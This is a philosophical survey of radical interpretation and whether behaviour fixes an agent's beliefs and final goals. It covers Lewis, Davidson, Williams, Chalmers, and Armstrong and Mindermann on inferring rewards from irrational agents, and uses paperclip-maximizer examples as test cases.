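Jeffrey's theory leads to underdetermination, as the parcel example shows. Savage's theory avoids this with much stronger axioms, but it faces the problem of inapplicability, because hardly anyone satisfies them. The axioms require the agent to rank every function from states of the world to consequences, including the constant acts. A constant act would have to produce the same consequence if a meteorite killed everyone next year as it would if humanity lasted another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that a theory like Savage's needs only two constant acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that someone who takes the possibility of the meteorite seriously won't believe even these two are possible.

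Elliott thinks the objection to Savage depends on how many things the agent cares about. If an agent cares about many details, few acts will guarantee it a particular consequence whatever happens. But if it distinguishes only two or three consequences, then for each one there might well be an act that guarantees it, given a suitable choice of states. So Savage's assumption that such acts exist is sometimes harmless, though not for people, who usually care about many things.

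Other theorists add information to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them, which is enough to fix the probabilities. But the interpreter was supposed to discover this ranking, and she can't read it off Karl's behaviour. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karl might prefer the truth of "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to the truth of "if there is beef, there will be beer". We can offer him chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that no choice of meals reveals which conditional he would rather have true.

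Elliott replies that none of this counts against Lewis, because Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. The axioms of such a theorem are usually much stronger than the theory requires. Jeffrey's theorem, for example, requires more propositions than any language has sentences, but someone who can think of only a few hundred propositions can still conform to Jeffrey's theory. Lewis needs Karl to be roughly the sort of agent that decision theory describes, but he doesn't need Karl's preferences to have enough structure for anyone to deduce his beliefs and desires from them. Elliott traces the idea that preferences must determine beliefs and desires to behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century and finds no sign of it in common-sense psychology.

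Elliott also denies that Karl's choice between two options would always reveal which he prefers, though an interpreter who applies such theorems to choices has to assume it. At any moment Karl could do many things. In Elliott's example he has a hundred options, and to learn how he ranks the eighty-third and the eighty-fourth, we have to imagine that only those two are available. If Karl doesn't notice that the other ninety-eight have gone, it is hard to see why he would behave any differently. If he does notice, he has learned something extraordinary about his situation and his other beliefs would probably change too, so we could infer little about his current preferences from what he would then do.

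Lewis instead asked what Karl would do if he had had different evidence. This question is more natural, but its answer reveals less about Karl's preferences, because there are hardly any sights and sounds from which he would learn only that he must do one of two things. Elliott concludes that choices determine even less than Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think.

This still defends Lewis, because he did not expect choices alone to settle what someone believes and desires. Elliott illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Williams. An option-fatalist is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she in fact does. Anything she does is therefore rational, since the only option she believes she has is always the best one. So we could interpret Karl as an option-fatalist if all we had to do was make his behaviour rational. We can exclude this interpretation because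 nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had an ordinary life would end up with such an opinion.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to evidence and object that the interpreter would first have to know what Karl's evidence was and what he believed before he received it, which are facts about his mind. Elliott answers that the interpreter can solve for all the unknowns together, as with simultaneous equations, by looking for the combination of evidence, options, beliefs and desires that best satisfies all the constraints.

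This seems right as an account of Lewis, and it means that no single theorem has to do everything. The trilemma remains a serious difficulty for Davidson, who needed the theorem to supply the data for charity. Lewis must instead show that the other constraints are strong enough to settle what choices leave open, and Elliott grants that Lewis gave little argument that they are.

### Bubble interpretations

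Lewis sketched an argument that a person's choices and evidence leave much about their beliefs and desires undetermined. Williams (2016) works it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism*. He imagines that Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. Karl hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them.

The obvious explanation is that Karl believes he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich in it than poor. The alternative is that he believes he lives in a bubble, where everything within a few hundred miles of him behaves as usual but the world beyond is quite unlike ours and may even be empty. On this explanation, he wants to be rich in a world like that but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one. Since he is sure he isn't in a normal world, this indifference never affects what he does, and he hits the seesaw on either explanation.

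One might expect some later choice to give the bubble-believer away. To see why none does, sort the possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds belong to the same cell if nothing that Karl could immediately perceive or do would distinguish them. A normal world and its bubble twin share a cell. Elliott gives a numerical case with three worlds in one cell:

| World | Probability, sensible | Utility, sensible | Probability, twisted | Utility, twisted |
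|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| w₂ | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| w₃ | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The cell has a total probability of 0.6 on both interpretations. Its expected value is also the same:

- Sensible: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7
- Twisted: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7

Each of Karl's options consists of whole cells, so the two interpretations always agree about which option is best. New evidence doesn't make them disagree either, because it rules out whole cells and leaves the proportions within the others unchanged. This assumes Karl's basic values stay fixed. Elliott notes that if those values changed systematically with Karl's beliefs, the two interpretations might eventually predict different behaviour, though he doubts this would help much.

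Unlike the parcel example, this one changes what the agent wants. Suppose that w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ only in the number of paperclips in a galaxy that the agent will never see or affect, and that w₃ has the most. On the sensible interpretation, the agent wants more paperclips in that galaxy. On the twisted one, it is indifferent between w₁ and w₂ and likes w₃ least. A final goal of maximizing paperclips concerns the whole universe, and an agent's choices within the part it can see or affect may not show whether it has that goal or a more local one.

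The size of the bubble depends on one's view of perception and action. It barely extends beyond the mind if we directly perceive only our own sensations, but it is enormous if we directly perceive stars. Williams thinks every view leaves some bubble.

Williams's argument so far relies on Jeffrey's theory, but Lewis preferred causal decision theory. On that theory, an agent calculates an act's expected utility under each hypothesis about the causal background, which the act can't change, and then averages the results, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. Williams shows that this blocks the simplest way of twisting an interpretation. Suppose a politician is 98 per cent confident that her world is normal and 2 per cent confident that there is hellfire outside her bubble. Announcing a progressive tax would have a utility of 10 in a normal world and −100 if there is hellfire, so its expected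 utility is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8.

Suppose we exchange the probabilities and utilities of the two worlds in which she makes the announcement, but not those of the two in which she stays silent. If she was as likely to speak as not, each background now has a probability of 0.5, and the announcement is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. On Jeffrey's theory, the exchange would not change the announcement's value. If we also exchange the probabilities and utilities of the two silent worlds, the bubble-believer interpretation fits her choices again, because the average then contains the same terms in a different order.

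An interpreter who knows how Karl's brain works may be able to do better. Suppose that his beliefs and desires are separate physical states, so that the same beliefs can occur with different desires, and vice versa. Elliott points out that the cell is worth 6 if we combine the sensible probabilities in the table with the twisted utilities, and 4.5 if we combine the twisted probabilities with the sensible utilities. So the two systems of belief play different roles in the mind, even though each gives the same result when combined with its own utilities. But this doesn't exclude every rival. If we reverse the order of the sensible numbers, so that the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the utilities are 9, 6 and 3, the cell is again worth 7, and recombining the parts reveals no difference.

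Williams considers three replies an interpretationist might make. The interpretationist could accept that there is no fact about whether Karl has thoughts about distant stars or only about a bubble in which it looks as if there were stars, though few people would. She could give up the idea that interpretation is mainly about making sense of choices in the light of evidence. Or she could look for further constraints, as Lewis did when he required attitudes to be reasonable as well as to fit the person's choices and evidence.

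### Agents who may be irrational

All of these interpreters assume that the agent chooses more or less rationally, given its beliefs and desires. Real people make systematic mistakes, and an interpreter who doesn't know what those mistakes are has to solve for them too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer a reward function. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how good it is for that person. One aim of this research is to let AI systems learn what people want without anyone having to write it down. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, or that better actions are more likely and mistakes are random. But human mistakes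 are often systematic, and these methods will treat a repeated mistake as a sign of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a human being as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies what the person does in every situation. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's actual policy, π, when p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the whole of π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so she can't learn anything from further observation.

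Even so, every reward function is compatible with π. For any R, there is a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it is given, so p(R) = π. For example, a paperclip maker might love paperclips and plan well, hate them and consistently act against that preference, or want only to be left alone and make paperclips by reflex.

This differs from the ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Doubling all the rewards changes neither the best policy nor the order of the person's preferences, so nothing important is lost. If watching an ideally rational person in a few environments leaves her preferences unclear, we can watch her in more, but this needn't help when her rationality is itself in doubt. The practical stakes are also high. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever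 an AI system does on the person's behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, are common in machine learning, and the usual response is to prefer simple hypotheses. We never observe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the simplest theory that fits our observations implies that it will. Perhaps the simplest combination of planner and reward function is likewise the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then describe three degenerate pairs, all compatible with π:

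- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for doing anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards of the greedy pair made negative.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself, because we can get π from any such pair by running the planner on the reward function. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only a few lines of code in addition to π, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. This result depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name. It holds for languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the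 largest number in a list, need only short programs.

There is a similar problem with reversed preferences. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a person wants R and pursues it with ordinary human competence, her choices also fit an account on which she wants the opposite of R and is incompetent in exactly the way that would produce those choices. This second account needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to reject it.

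Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable account of a human being is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account has to specify how large each bias is. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number influences how much people then offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a single person may change her mind about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. An account that settles all these questions contains a lot of information that isn't in π. People have also long failed to find a simple way to infer people's goals from their behaviour, which is some further evidence for the conjecture. The conjecture is plausible, but much of the result doesn't depend on it. Even without it, simplicity doesn't favour the reasonable account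 over its reversal. The conjecture adds that simplicity favours the degenerate accounts over the reasonable one.

An interpretationist can object that a policy is only part of the interpreter's evidence, since Lewis's interpreter knows everything physical about Karl, including what goes on inside his head. If she could find the state that encodes Karl's goals, she could ask what he would do if that state were different. On the account with a planner that ignores rewards, he would act as before, so that account is wrong if he wouldn't. But this test can't rule out the reversed account. If a change in Karl's brain replaces R with another reward function S, then on the reversed account it replaces −R with −S, and (−p)(−S) is the same policy as p(S). As with Elliott's reordered numbers, the two accounts imply the same behaviour after every change we could make.

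An interpretationist will say that a state which reliably leads Karl away from something can't be a desire for it. This is a reasonable assumption about what desires are, but not something we could observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They compare their result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". They write as though the person has a true reward function that the observer may fail to find. An interpretationist would instead say that if the physical facts and the right constraints on interpretation didn't favour R over −R, it would be indeterminate which of them the person wanted.

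Later work on identifying rewards supports the view that assumptions about the planner are crucial. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that one can recover a reward function, up to a constant, by observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes a particular kind of planner, which chooses better actions more often but not always. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. In their simulations, learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the learned planners were only approximate, which reduced accuracy much more than learning the planner improved it.

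## Choosing between interpretations that fit equally well

An interpreter who takes account of everything an agent does, and everything it would do given other evidence, may still have to choose between a sensible interpretation, a bubble interpretation and a reversed one. Interpretationists have proposed several principles for choosing. Most began as ways to exclude silly beliefs, and what they imply about final goals is often not obvious.

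### Davidson's extension of charity to values

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) describes how charity about truth works in the simplest cases. The interpreter takes a sentence to be about whatever regularly causes the speaker to hold it true, so if rain regularly causes Karl to hold "Es regnet" true, she takes it to be about rain. She may revise this reading later. If another of Karl's sentences seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, accepting it should make him more confident that it is raining, and if it doesn't, she has probably misread one of the two. But she can't interpret most of his plain sentences as false, because then nothing would connect them to rain or roofs. None of this restricts what Karl wants, since he can be right about the rain whether he loves it or hates it.

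In "Expressing Evaluations", a 1984 lecture, Davidson extends charity to values. The interpreter has to find out what Karl's preferences are about. Davidson thinks she can do this only by picking out objects that affect them both and assuming that these objects cause Karl to want roughly what they cause her to want. She therefore has to match his values with her own in enough matters "to give point to our differences". He concludes that creatures with thoughts necessarily share our leading values.

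According to *Finding Value in Davidson* (Myers 2020), Davidson believed that a theory of interpretation can solve for desires only if it applies a principle of charity to them that is analogous to the one for beliefs. The analogy seems weaker than Davidson needs. If dogs regularly cause Karl to hold a sentence true, the sentence is probably about dogs and probably true when he accepts it. If dogs regularly cause him to want something, his desire is probably about dogs, but he may want them to come nearer or to go away. The interpreter can often find out which by watching what he does, without assuming that he likes dogs because she does. So sharing a world with Karl helps her identify what his desires are about, but it doesn't show that they want the same things.

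Davidson gives another argument in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995). Two people disagree only if one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. Suppose Karl applies a certain word to people who run from every danger, and to nobody else. It is far more likely that the word means "cowardly" than that it means "brave" and Karl has a perverse view of courage. He can disagree with us about whether a particular rescue was brave only if he agrees with us about most other cases. Logic provides a more extreme example. If Karl accepts a compound sentence when and only when he accepts both of its parts, we translate the connective as "and", which guarantees that he reasons correctly from "A and B" to "A". Davidson generalizes that the more basic a norm is to making sense of an agent, the less content there is in the idea that the agent disagrees with us about it.

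Charity does not require agreement on every value. If we only need enough common ground, a paperclip maximizer might provide it. It has mostly true beliefs about wire and presses, rarely contradicts itself, and takes effective means to its end. We might then understand it well enough to disagree with it about paperclips. But Davidson also holds that if we can't attribute a difference in values to ignorance or confusion, the difference is not genuine, and we have probably interpreted the agent badly. He expects people who know the facts and fully understand each other to agree on their basic values. On this stronger view, a well-informed and clear-headed paperclip maximizer is impossible. We might be able to explain its preference by learning that a manufacturer built it to want paperclips, but that would not show that it was ignorant or confused.

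The argument about disagreement doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It concerns judgements, such as that an act is brave or good, and an agent might share most of our judgements about what is good while wanting something else. Davidson finds it hard to see how wanting something and judging it desirable could be entirely independent. But they needn't be entirely independent for an agent to have one final goal that it doesn't think is good.

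When an interpreter finds no common ground with an agent, history gives us some reason to suspect first that the interpreter has missed it. Davidson recalls that Darwin took the people of Patagonia for simple brutes whose language was a series of grunts. In the 1880s a missionary, Thomas Bridges, found that the language had a complex structure and a vocabulary that nobody had suspected.

### Grandy and explicable mistakes

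Gibson (2010) explains in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that Grandy proposed the principle of humanity because he thought we predict what other people will do by imagining what we would do if we had their beliefs and desires. This works only if their beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do, so Grandy wanted interpreters to make the pattern of these relations as similar to our own as possible.

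In Grandy's example, Paul is at a party and says "John is a philosopher". He has misheard someone describe Ron, who is standing nearby, as a philatelist. There is a philosopher named John out in the garden, but Paul has never seen or heard of him. An interpreter who maximizes the speaker's true beliefs should take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity asks how Paul could have come by his belief, and concludes that he has a false belief about Ron. Grandy prefers "an explicable falsehood" to "a mysterious truth", and most people would surely agree.

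Davidson later made room for mistakes of this kind. On Gibson's reading, however, he still judged an interpretation by how well the agent's beliefs respond to evidence, whereas Grandy's pattern may also include the ways people typically reason badly. Suppose Karl refuses to fly after reading about a plane crash. Grandy's interpreter can readily conclude that he overestimates the danger, because she would probably make the same mistake. Davidson's interpreter would count the overestimate against her interpretation, although she might still accept that interpretation if the alternatives were worse.

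Replacing agreement with norms of evidence also helps Davidson answer an objection from the philosopher John Heil. Heil argued that if a person's attitudes depend on interpretation, the interpreter's attitudes must depend on another interpreter, and so on without end. Gibson thinks that this regress arises only if charity means agreement with an interpreter, and that norms of evidence avoid it because they don't refer to anyone's opinions. The regress is harder to avoid for values, since Davidson asks the interpreter to match Karl's values with her own. To leave the interpreter's values out, Davidson would need norms about which things are worth wanting.

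The principle of humanity concerns the pattern of an agent's attitudes, so its implications for final goals depend on how the agent came to have those goals. Someone who spent a lonely childhood making paperclip chains with a beloved grandfather might come to treasure paperclips for their own sake, and we can imagine doing the same. It is much harder to imagine sacrificing everything else for them. If an agent's history is nothing like a human life, imagining ourselves in its place may be of little use. Grandy's reason for the principle was that it helps us predict behaviour. If we could predict such an agent's behaviour much better by supposing that it wants paperclips, that reason would no longer count against the supposition.

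### Lewis's change of view

In 1974 Lewis thought that the correct interpretation of Karl does best overall on two principles. His principle of rationalization requires Karl's attitudes to provide good reasons for his behaviour. Charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. Elliott quotes Lewis's suggestion for making charity more precise, which is that there must be a common inductive method, M, and a common system of basic intrinsic values, U, such that:

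- M would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his;
- U would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his.

Karl may therefore want to eat powdered beetles if he believes they cure fevers, but he has to care about his health roughly as much as we care about ours. A final goal of maximizing paperclips would violate this condition, because no system of values that gave Karl such a goal would also lead to our desires. The violation might be worth accepting, but only if it made much better sense of what Karl does.

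From 1983 onwards, Lewis put fit first. He represented an agent by a probability distribution P, which captures how the agent forms beliefs in response to evidence, and a utility function U, which captures its basic values. The desirability of a piece of behaviour b is its expected utility over possible worlds w, given evidence e:

D(b after e) = Σ P(w | e & b) · U(w)

P and U fit the agent if, for every possible course of evidence, the agent would respond with behaviour at least as desirable as any alternative. Lewis called the model oversimplified, partly because it leaves out intentions and assumes that basic desires never change.

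Many pairs of P and U fit equally well, and Lewis used what he called principles of humanity to choose among them. These favour the attitudes we would consider reasonable in someone who has lived the agent's life, and no longer require the agent to share our basic values. They set "a priori—albeit defeasible" presumptions, as Lewis described them, about what agents believe and want. Elliott distinguishes three kinds.

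Some presumptions concern basic desires, such as the presumption against ascribing a craving for a saucer of mud. Others concern inductive habits, that is, which hypotheses an agent finds plausible before it has any evidence. Let an emerald be "grue" if someone has examined it and it is green, or nobody has examined it and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect unexamined emeralds to be green too. Someone who expected them to be grue would expect them to be blue, so we should not ascribe this habit to people without a special reason.

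The remaining presumptions concern what attitudes can be about. Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them are really alike. Green emeralds resemble each other more than grue ones do. An attitude's content is gerrymandered if stating that content requires an arbitrary patchwork of conditions. Lewis's example is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

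Fit may not exclude this desire. Suppose that Karl, who was born on a Tuesday, takes good care of his health. The Monday desire explains this as well as an ordinary desire for a long life does. Karl would presumably still take care of his health if he discovered that he had really been born on a Monday. An interpreter can reconcile this with the Monday desire by supposing that the discovery would also convince him that healthy living makes an even number of weeks more likely. She then needs the presumption against gerrymandered contents, or the one against strange inductive habits, to explain why this interpretation is wrong.

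Naturalness does little to exclude a preference for paperclips. A paperclip is not a natural object in the way that an electron is, but "paperclip" is no more arbitrary a category than "watch" or "banknote", and people can certainly want watches and banknotes. Hurley's limits on eligible content also do little to exclude the preference. The presumption about basic desires, by contrast, counts against wanting paperclips for their own sake.

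The presumption against bizarre basic desires is defeasible, but it is not obvious what could defeat it. If the paperclip interpretation were the only one that fitted an agent's behaviour, the agent would want paperclips. But an ingenious interpreter can nearly always find a rival. She might say that the agent wants to relieve suffering and believes, whatever evidence it receives, that each new paperclip relieves some. This gives the agent a more reasonable desire, but also a belief that nobody who learned from experience would keep. Whether it is a better interpretation depends on how we weigh the presumption about basic desires against the one about inductive habits. Elliott notes that Lewis only sketched his principles of fit and said even less about the principle of humanity.

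### Williams and the most rational interpretation

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, relies on facts about reasons instead of common-sense presumptions. His theory starts with perception and action. A metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature of a room because its function is to bend in a particular way at each temperature, and he thinks our senses represent the things around us in roughly the same way. Given what an agent perceives and decides to do, the correct interpretation of the mental states between perception and action is the one that makes the agent most rational. This includes both structural rationality, such as having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends, and substantive rationality, which is responding to good reasons.

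Pautz, reviewing Williams's book, gives an example of why structural rationality isn't enough. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, a human ancestor who has no language, and she moves out of its way. We would say she believes it is coming towards her and wants to avoid pain. But her behaviour makes just as much sense if she believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit and hurt her, and thinks stepping aside will magically make it turn round. Substantive rationality excludes this interpretation because Sally's eyes give her reason to believe the rock is coming, she has reason to avoid pain, and she has no reason to believe stepping aside would turn a rock round.

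Williams treats facts about justification as a basic part of his theory, so he doesn't need to compare Sally's values with anybody else's. But the facts he lists in his summary concern when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action, not when a final desire is justified. Pautz also notes that Williams says less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief, and asks what makes some final desires reasonable and others not.

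Pautz (2021) suggests that feelings such as pleasure and pain give us reasons to want things, much as visual experiences give us reasons to believe things, and counts this in favour of a theory like Williams's. Someone in horrible pain tends to want it to stop, and this connection seems necessary, not just a fact about how humans happen to be. The theory could explain why. Pain by its nature gives a reason to want it to stop, and desires by their nature tend to follow reasons.

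If feelings are the only source of reasons for final desires, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to want as many paperclips as possible. A person who enjoys making paperclips has a reason to make them, but only for the sake of the enjoyment. On this view, an agent that feels nothing has no reason to want anything for its own sake, so it has no more reason to adopt any other final goal than to want paperclips. Substantive rationality counts against the paperclip goal only if the agent has better reason to want something else, or if it is irrational to want something for no reason. Both kinds of Humean that Broome discusses would deny that a single final desire can be irrational in this way.

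*Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) also makes naturalness depend on reasons. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and infers that all red balls do. If her concept of red stood for a gerrymandered property, her hypothesis would be a poor explanation of what she saw, and she would be responding badly to her evidence. The ordinary interpretation makes her more rational, so it is correct. This explains why our concepts usually stand for fairly natural properties, but not why we can't have gerrymandered desires. Karl might use the concepts of a Monday and an even number sensibly whenever he explains or predicts something, and still have the Monday desire. To rule out that desire, Williams again needs an account of which final desires are reasonable.

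### The objections of Pautz and Chalmers

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers argues that Williams doesn't need substantive rationality. Williams introduced it to solve the problem of bubble interpretations, but Chalmers thinks perception can solve it. Suppose Sally can perceive things up to 100 metres away. Her perception represents distances within that range, and her thoughts can inherit these contents. She can then think about something 200 metres away by combining shorter distances. Her thoughts about the world beyond the bubble therefore have definite contents, and we don't have to ask which contents would make her most reasonable.

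Williams replies that his theory of perception assigns contents to whole perceptual states, not to their parts. Even if it could assign a content to the part that is supposed to represent being one metre apart, that part's function might not settle which relation it represents. We can define a twisted relation that holds between the same pairs of things inside the bubble but different pairs outside it. Whenever Sally or any of her ancestors perceived two things one metre apart, the twisted relation also held between them. Williams accepts that a richer theory of perception might settle the matter, but he prefers to keep his theory simple and use substantive rationality to choose between the interpretations.

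Reasons for belief would not be enough for this, because different final goals can fit the same sensible beliefs. In Elliott's example of three worlds, we can keep the sensible probabilities but change the utilities from 3, 6 and 9 to 9, 6 and 7, and the expected value stays the same:

(0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 7) / 0.6 = 7

If the worlds again differ only in how many paperclips there are in a distant galaxy, the agent now prefers the world with the fewest instead of wanting more. To choose between the two sets of utilities, Williams would have to appeal to reasons for desire. Chalmers could instead appeal to structure inside the agent. Both philosophers think human thought may take place in an inner language, whose sentences have parts with their own meanings. If an agent's desire contains a symbol for "more" and a symbol for "paperclips", we can say what the agent wants without asking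 whether the desire is reasonable.

Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality is part of what it is to have a mind. We can easily imagine amoral people, and we have little trouble interpreting the ones we meet. People who don't learn from experience are only slightly harder to imagine, but it is much harder to clearly imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions or regularly acts against her own ends. Chalmers infers that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to our idea of an agent than morality or induction does. Like an amoral person, a paperclip maximizer is easy to imagine because its beliefs and desires fit together.

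Williams doesn't address this point in his reply. His theory can still allow for amoral people, because the most rational interpretation of an agent may represent it as fairly irrational. We could give a ruthless thief better morals by supposing that he thinks people enjoy having their houses burgled, but we would then have to suppose that he ignores what he sees and hears. The gain in moral rationality may not outweigh the loss of rationality in his beliefs. But if Williams answers Chalmers in this way, he must also allow for paperclip maximizers for the same reason.

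Chalmers prefers an alternative, inferentialism, on which a concept has the content that best makes certain central inferences valid. He would widen "valid" to include good means-end reasoning, but not morality or induction. This principle does not count against any final goal that an agent pursues coherently. Williams objects that an inferentialist needs a general account of which inferences are central to each concept. He knows of no such account for "cat", "game" or "carburettor", and thinks much of human thought is too messy to have one. Williams himself does not need one because he judges the rationality of the agent as a whole.

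Pautz's other objections concern which agents have beliefs and desires. Williams had required a separate inner state for each belief, to exclude machines that, like Peacocke's computer, look up their responses in an enormous table. Pautz imagines a twin of one of our ancestors who has the same experiences and dispositions, but whose brain is a network that doesn't divide into such states. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. Williams accepts this and revises his theory. On the revised theory, we first find the most detailed kind of interpretation that suits the agent's inner organization, which might consist of sentences, maps or something else, and then choose the most rational interpretation of that kind. Williams still denies that a machine with a look-up table shares our beliefs, so on his view two agents that would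 always behave alike need not have the same goals.

Pautz also thinks Williams ascribes overly precise thoughts to agents without language. He claims no normal human without language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Williams responds with a creature that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If it can want there to be exactly eleven sheep in the pen, a similar creature with a far better memory could have attitudes about millions. On Williams's view, an agent that bends wire and never speaks could want a precise and very large number of paperclips. Pautz's claim is only about normal humans, but if it extends to such an agent, we would have to ascribe a vaguer desire.

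The principles differ more in how they treat final goals than in how they treat beliefs:

| Principle | What it favours | What can outweigh it | Whether it counts against wanting paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity about beliefs | True beliefs about plain matters | Evidence of particular mistakes, but not of error in most plain matters | No |
| Charity about values | Values that match the interpreter's | Evidence of particular differences, given enough common ground | Weakly if common ground is enough; decisively if all differences must come from ignorance or confusion |
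| Grandy's humanity | Attitudes related to each other and the world as ours are | Arguably, better predictions from a less human pattern | Yes for an agent with a human history; otherwise unclear |
| Lewis's charity (1974) | Our inductive method and our basic values | Much better reasons for the agent's behaviour | Yes, strongly |
| Lewis's humanity (from 1983) | Reasonable basic desires, reasonable inductive habits and natural contents | Better fit, or one presumption against another | Yes, but only as a presumption about basic desires |
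| Substantive rationality | Responses to good reasons | Nothing outside rationality, but one kind of reason can outweigh another | Only if the agent has better reason to want something else, or needs a reason for its final goals |
| Validity of central inferences | Valid deduction and good means-end reasoning | Evidence of particular errors in reasoning | No |

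## Setting the standard for agents unlike us

Under most of these principles, the interpreter measures an agent against human beings in some way. With an ordinary man like Karl, she will usually conclude that he wants food, company and money, whether she relies on her own values, works out what his life would lead someone to want, or asks what people typically want.

For other agents, these standards can give different results. Suppose a stationery company builds a single machine to make paperclips, and the machine learns and plans well enough to count as an agent. Making paperclips for their own sake is pointless by our values, but it is what we would expect given the machine's history. It is hard to say what is typical of the machine's kind, since it is the only one.

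### Reading our values into others

The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that an interpreter who follows Lewis's 1974 principles will miss the differences that make interpretation important. Lewis's charity assumed that one system of basic values could lead both to our desires and to Karl's. In the chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Piper denies that Lewis is entitled to this assumption. On the model of the mind Lewis uses, things are valuable only because individuals desire them, so people share values only when their desires happen to coincide. Many people want food and shelter, but Piper thinks people mostly want different things.

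An interpreter may still suppose that Karl is basically like her, apart from superficial differences such as his background and appearance. Piper calls this a well-meant antidote to xenophobia that works only by ignoring how much people's motives differ. An interpreter who supposes this can't learn about those differences, even in theory, and will keep being baffled whenever an innocent conversation touches on a sensitive subject.

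Piper also objects to Lewis's requirement that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what he does. If an interpreter may credit Karl with any final desire she needs, she can make anything he does maximize his utility, so the requirement is trivial. She must also explain her own apparently irrational acts by final desires she doesn't know she has. Lewis's later theory answers much of this, because it requires an interpretation to fit what Karl would do as well as what he does. In an example from Elliott, someone who fears clowns is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if no circus ever comes to town. An interpreter who leaves out the fear will get this disposition wrong.

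The objection about values is harder to answer. Davidson would reply that an interpreter has to start from her own values, because she needs some agreement with Karl and can compare his judgements only with her own. If she assumed from the start that his values were completely unlike hers, she would have no reason to take his reaching for bread as a sign of one desire rather than another. Piper's own evidence supports this reply. She cites the Tabwa, an African people, to question whether our common-sense theory of persons holds for most people, but nobody could have learned how the Tabwa think without first interpreting them.

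However, an interpreter who begins with her own values can later drop an assumption about what Karl wants if it leads her to predict his behaviour badly. Davidson therefore needs constitutive charity as well to conclude that Karl can't differ from her in some basic value. Piper writes as though Karl's motives exist whatever method the interpreter uses to discover them, which constitutive charity denies. So neither Davidson nor Piper can refute the other without assuming what is in dispute.

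Piper's objection has much less force against Lewis's later view, on which fit comes first and our sense of what is reasonable only creates a presumption. An interpreter determined to find her own values in the paperclip machine might keep offering it money after it had stopped accepting any. On Lewis's later principles, she would have to stop attributing those values to it unless she could explain its refusals equally well.

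### What is typical of the kind

Lewis also stopped interpreting agents one at a time. According to Elliott, Lewis later wrote that he had conceded too much to Davidson in his 1974 paper. He had ignored the possibility that "deviant Karl" might believe something because of the role his inner state plays in more typical members of his kind.

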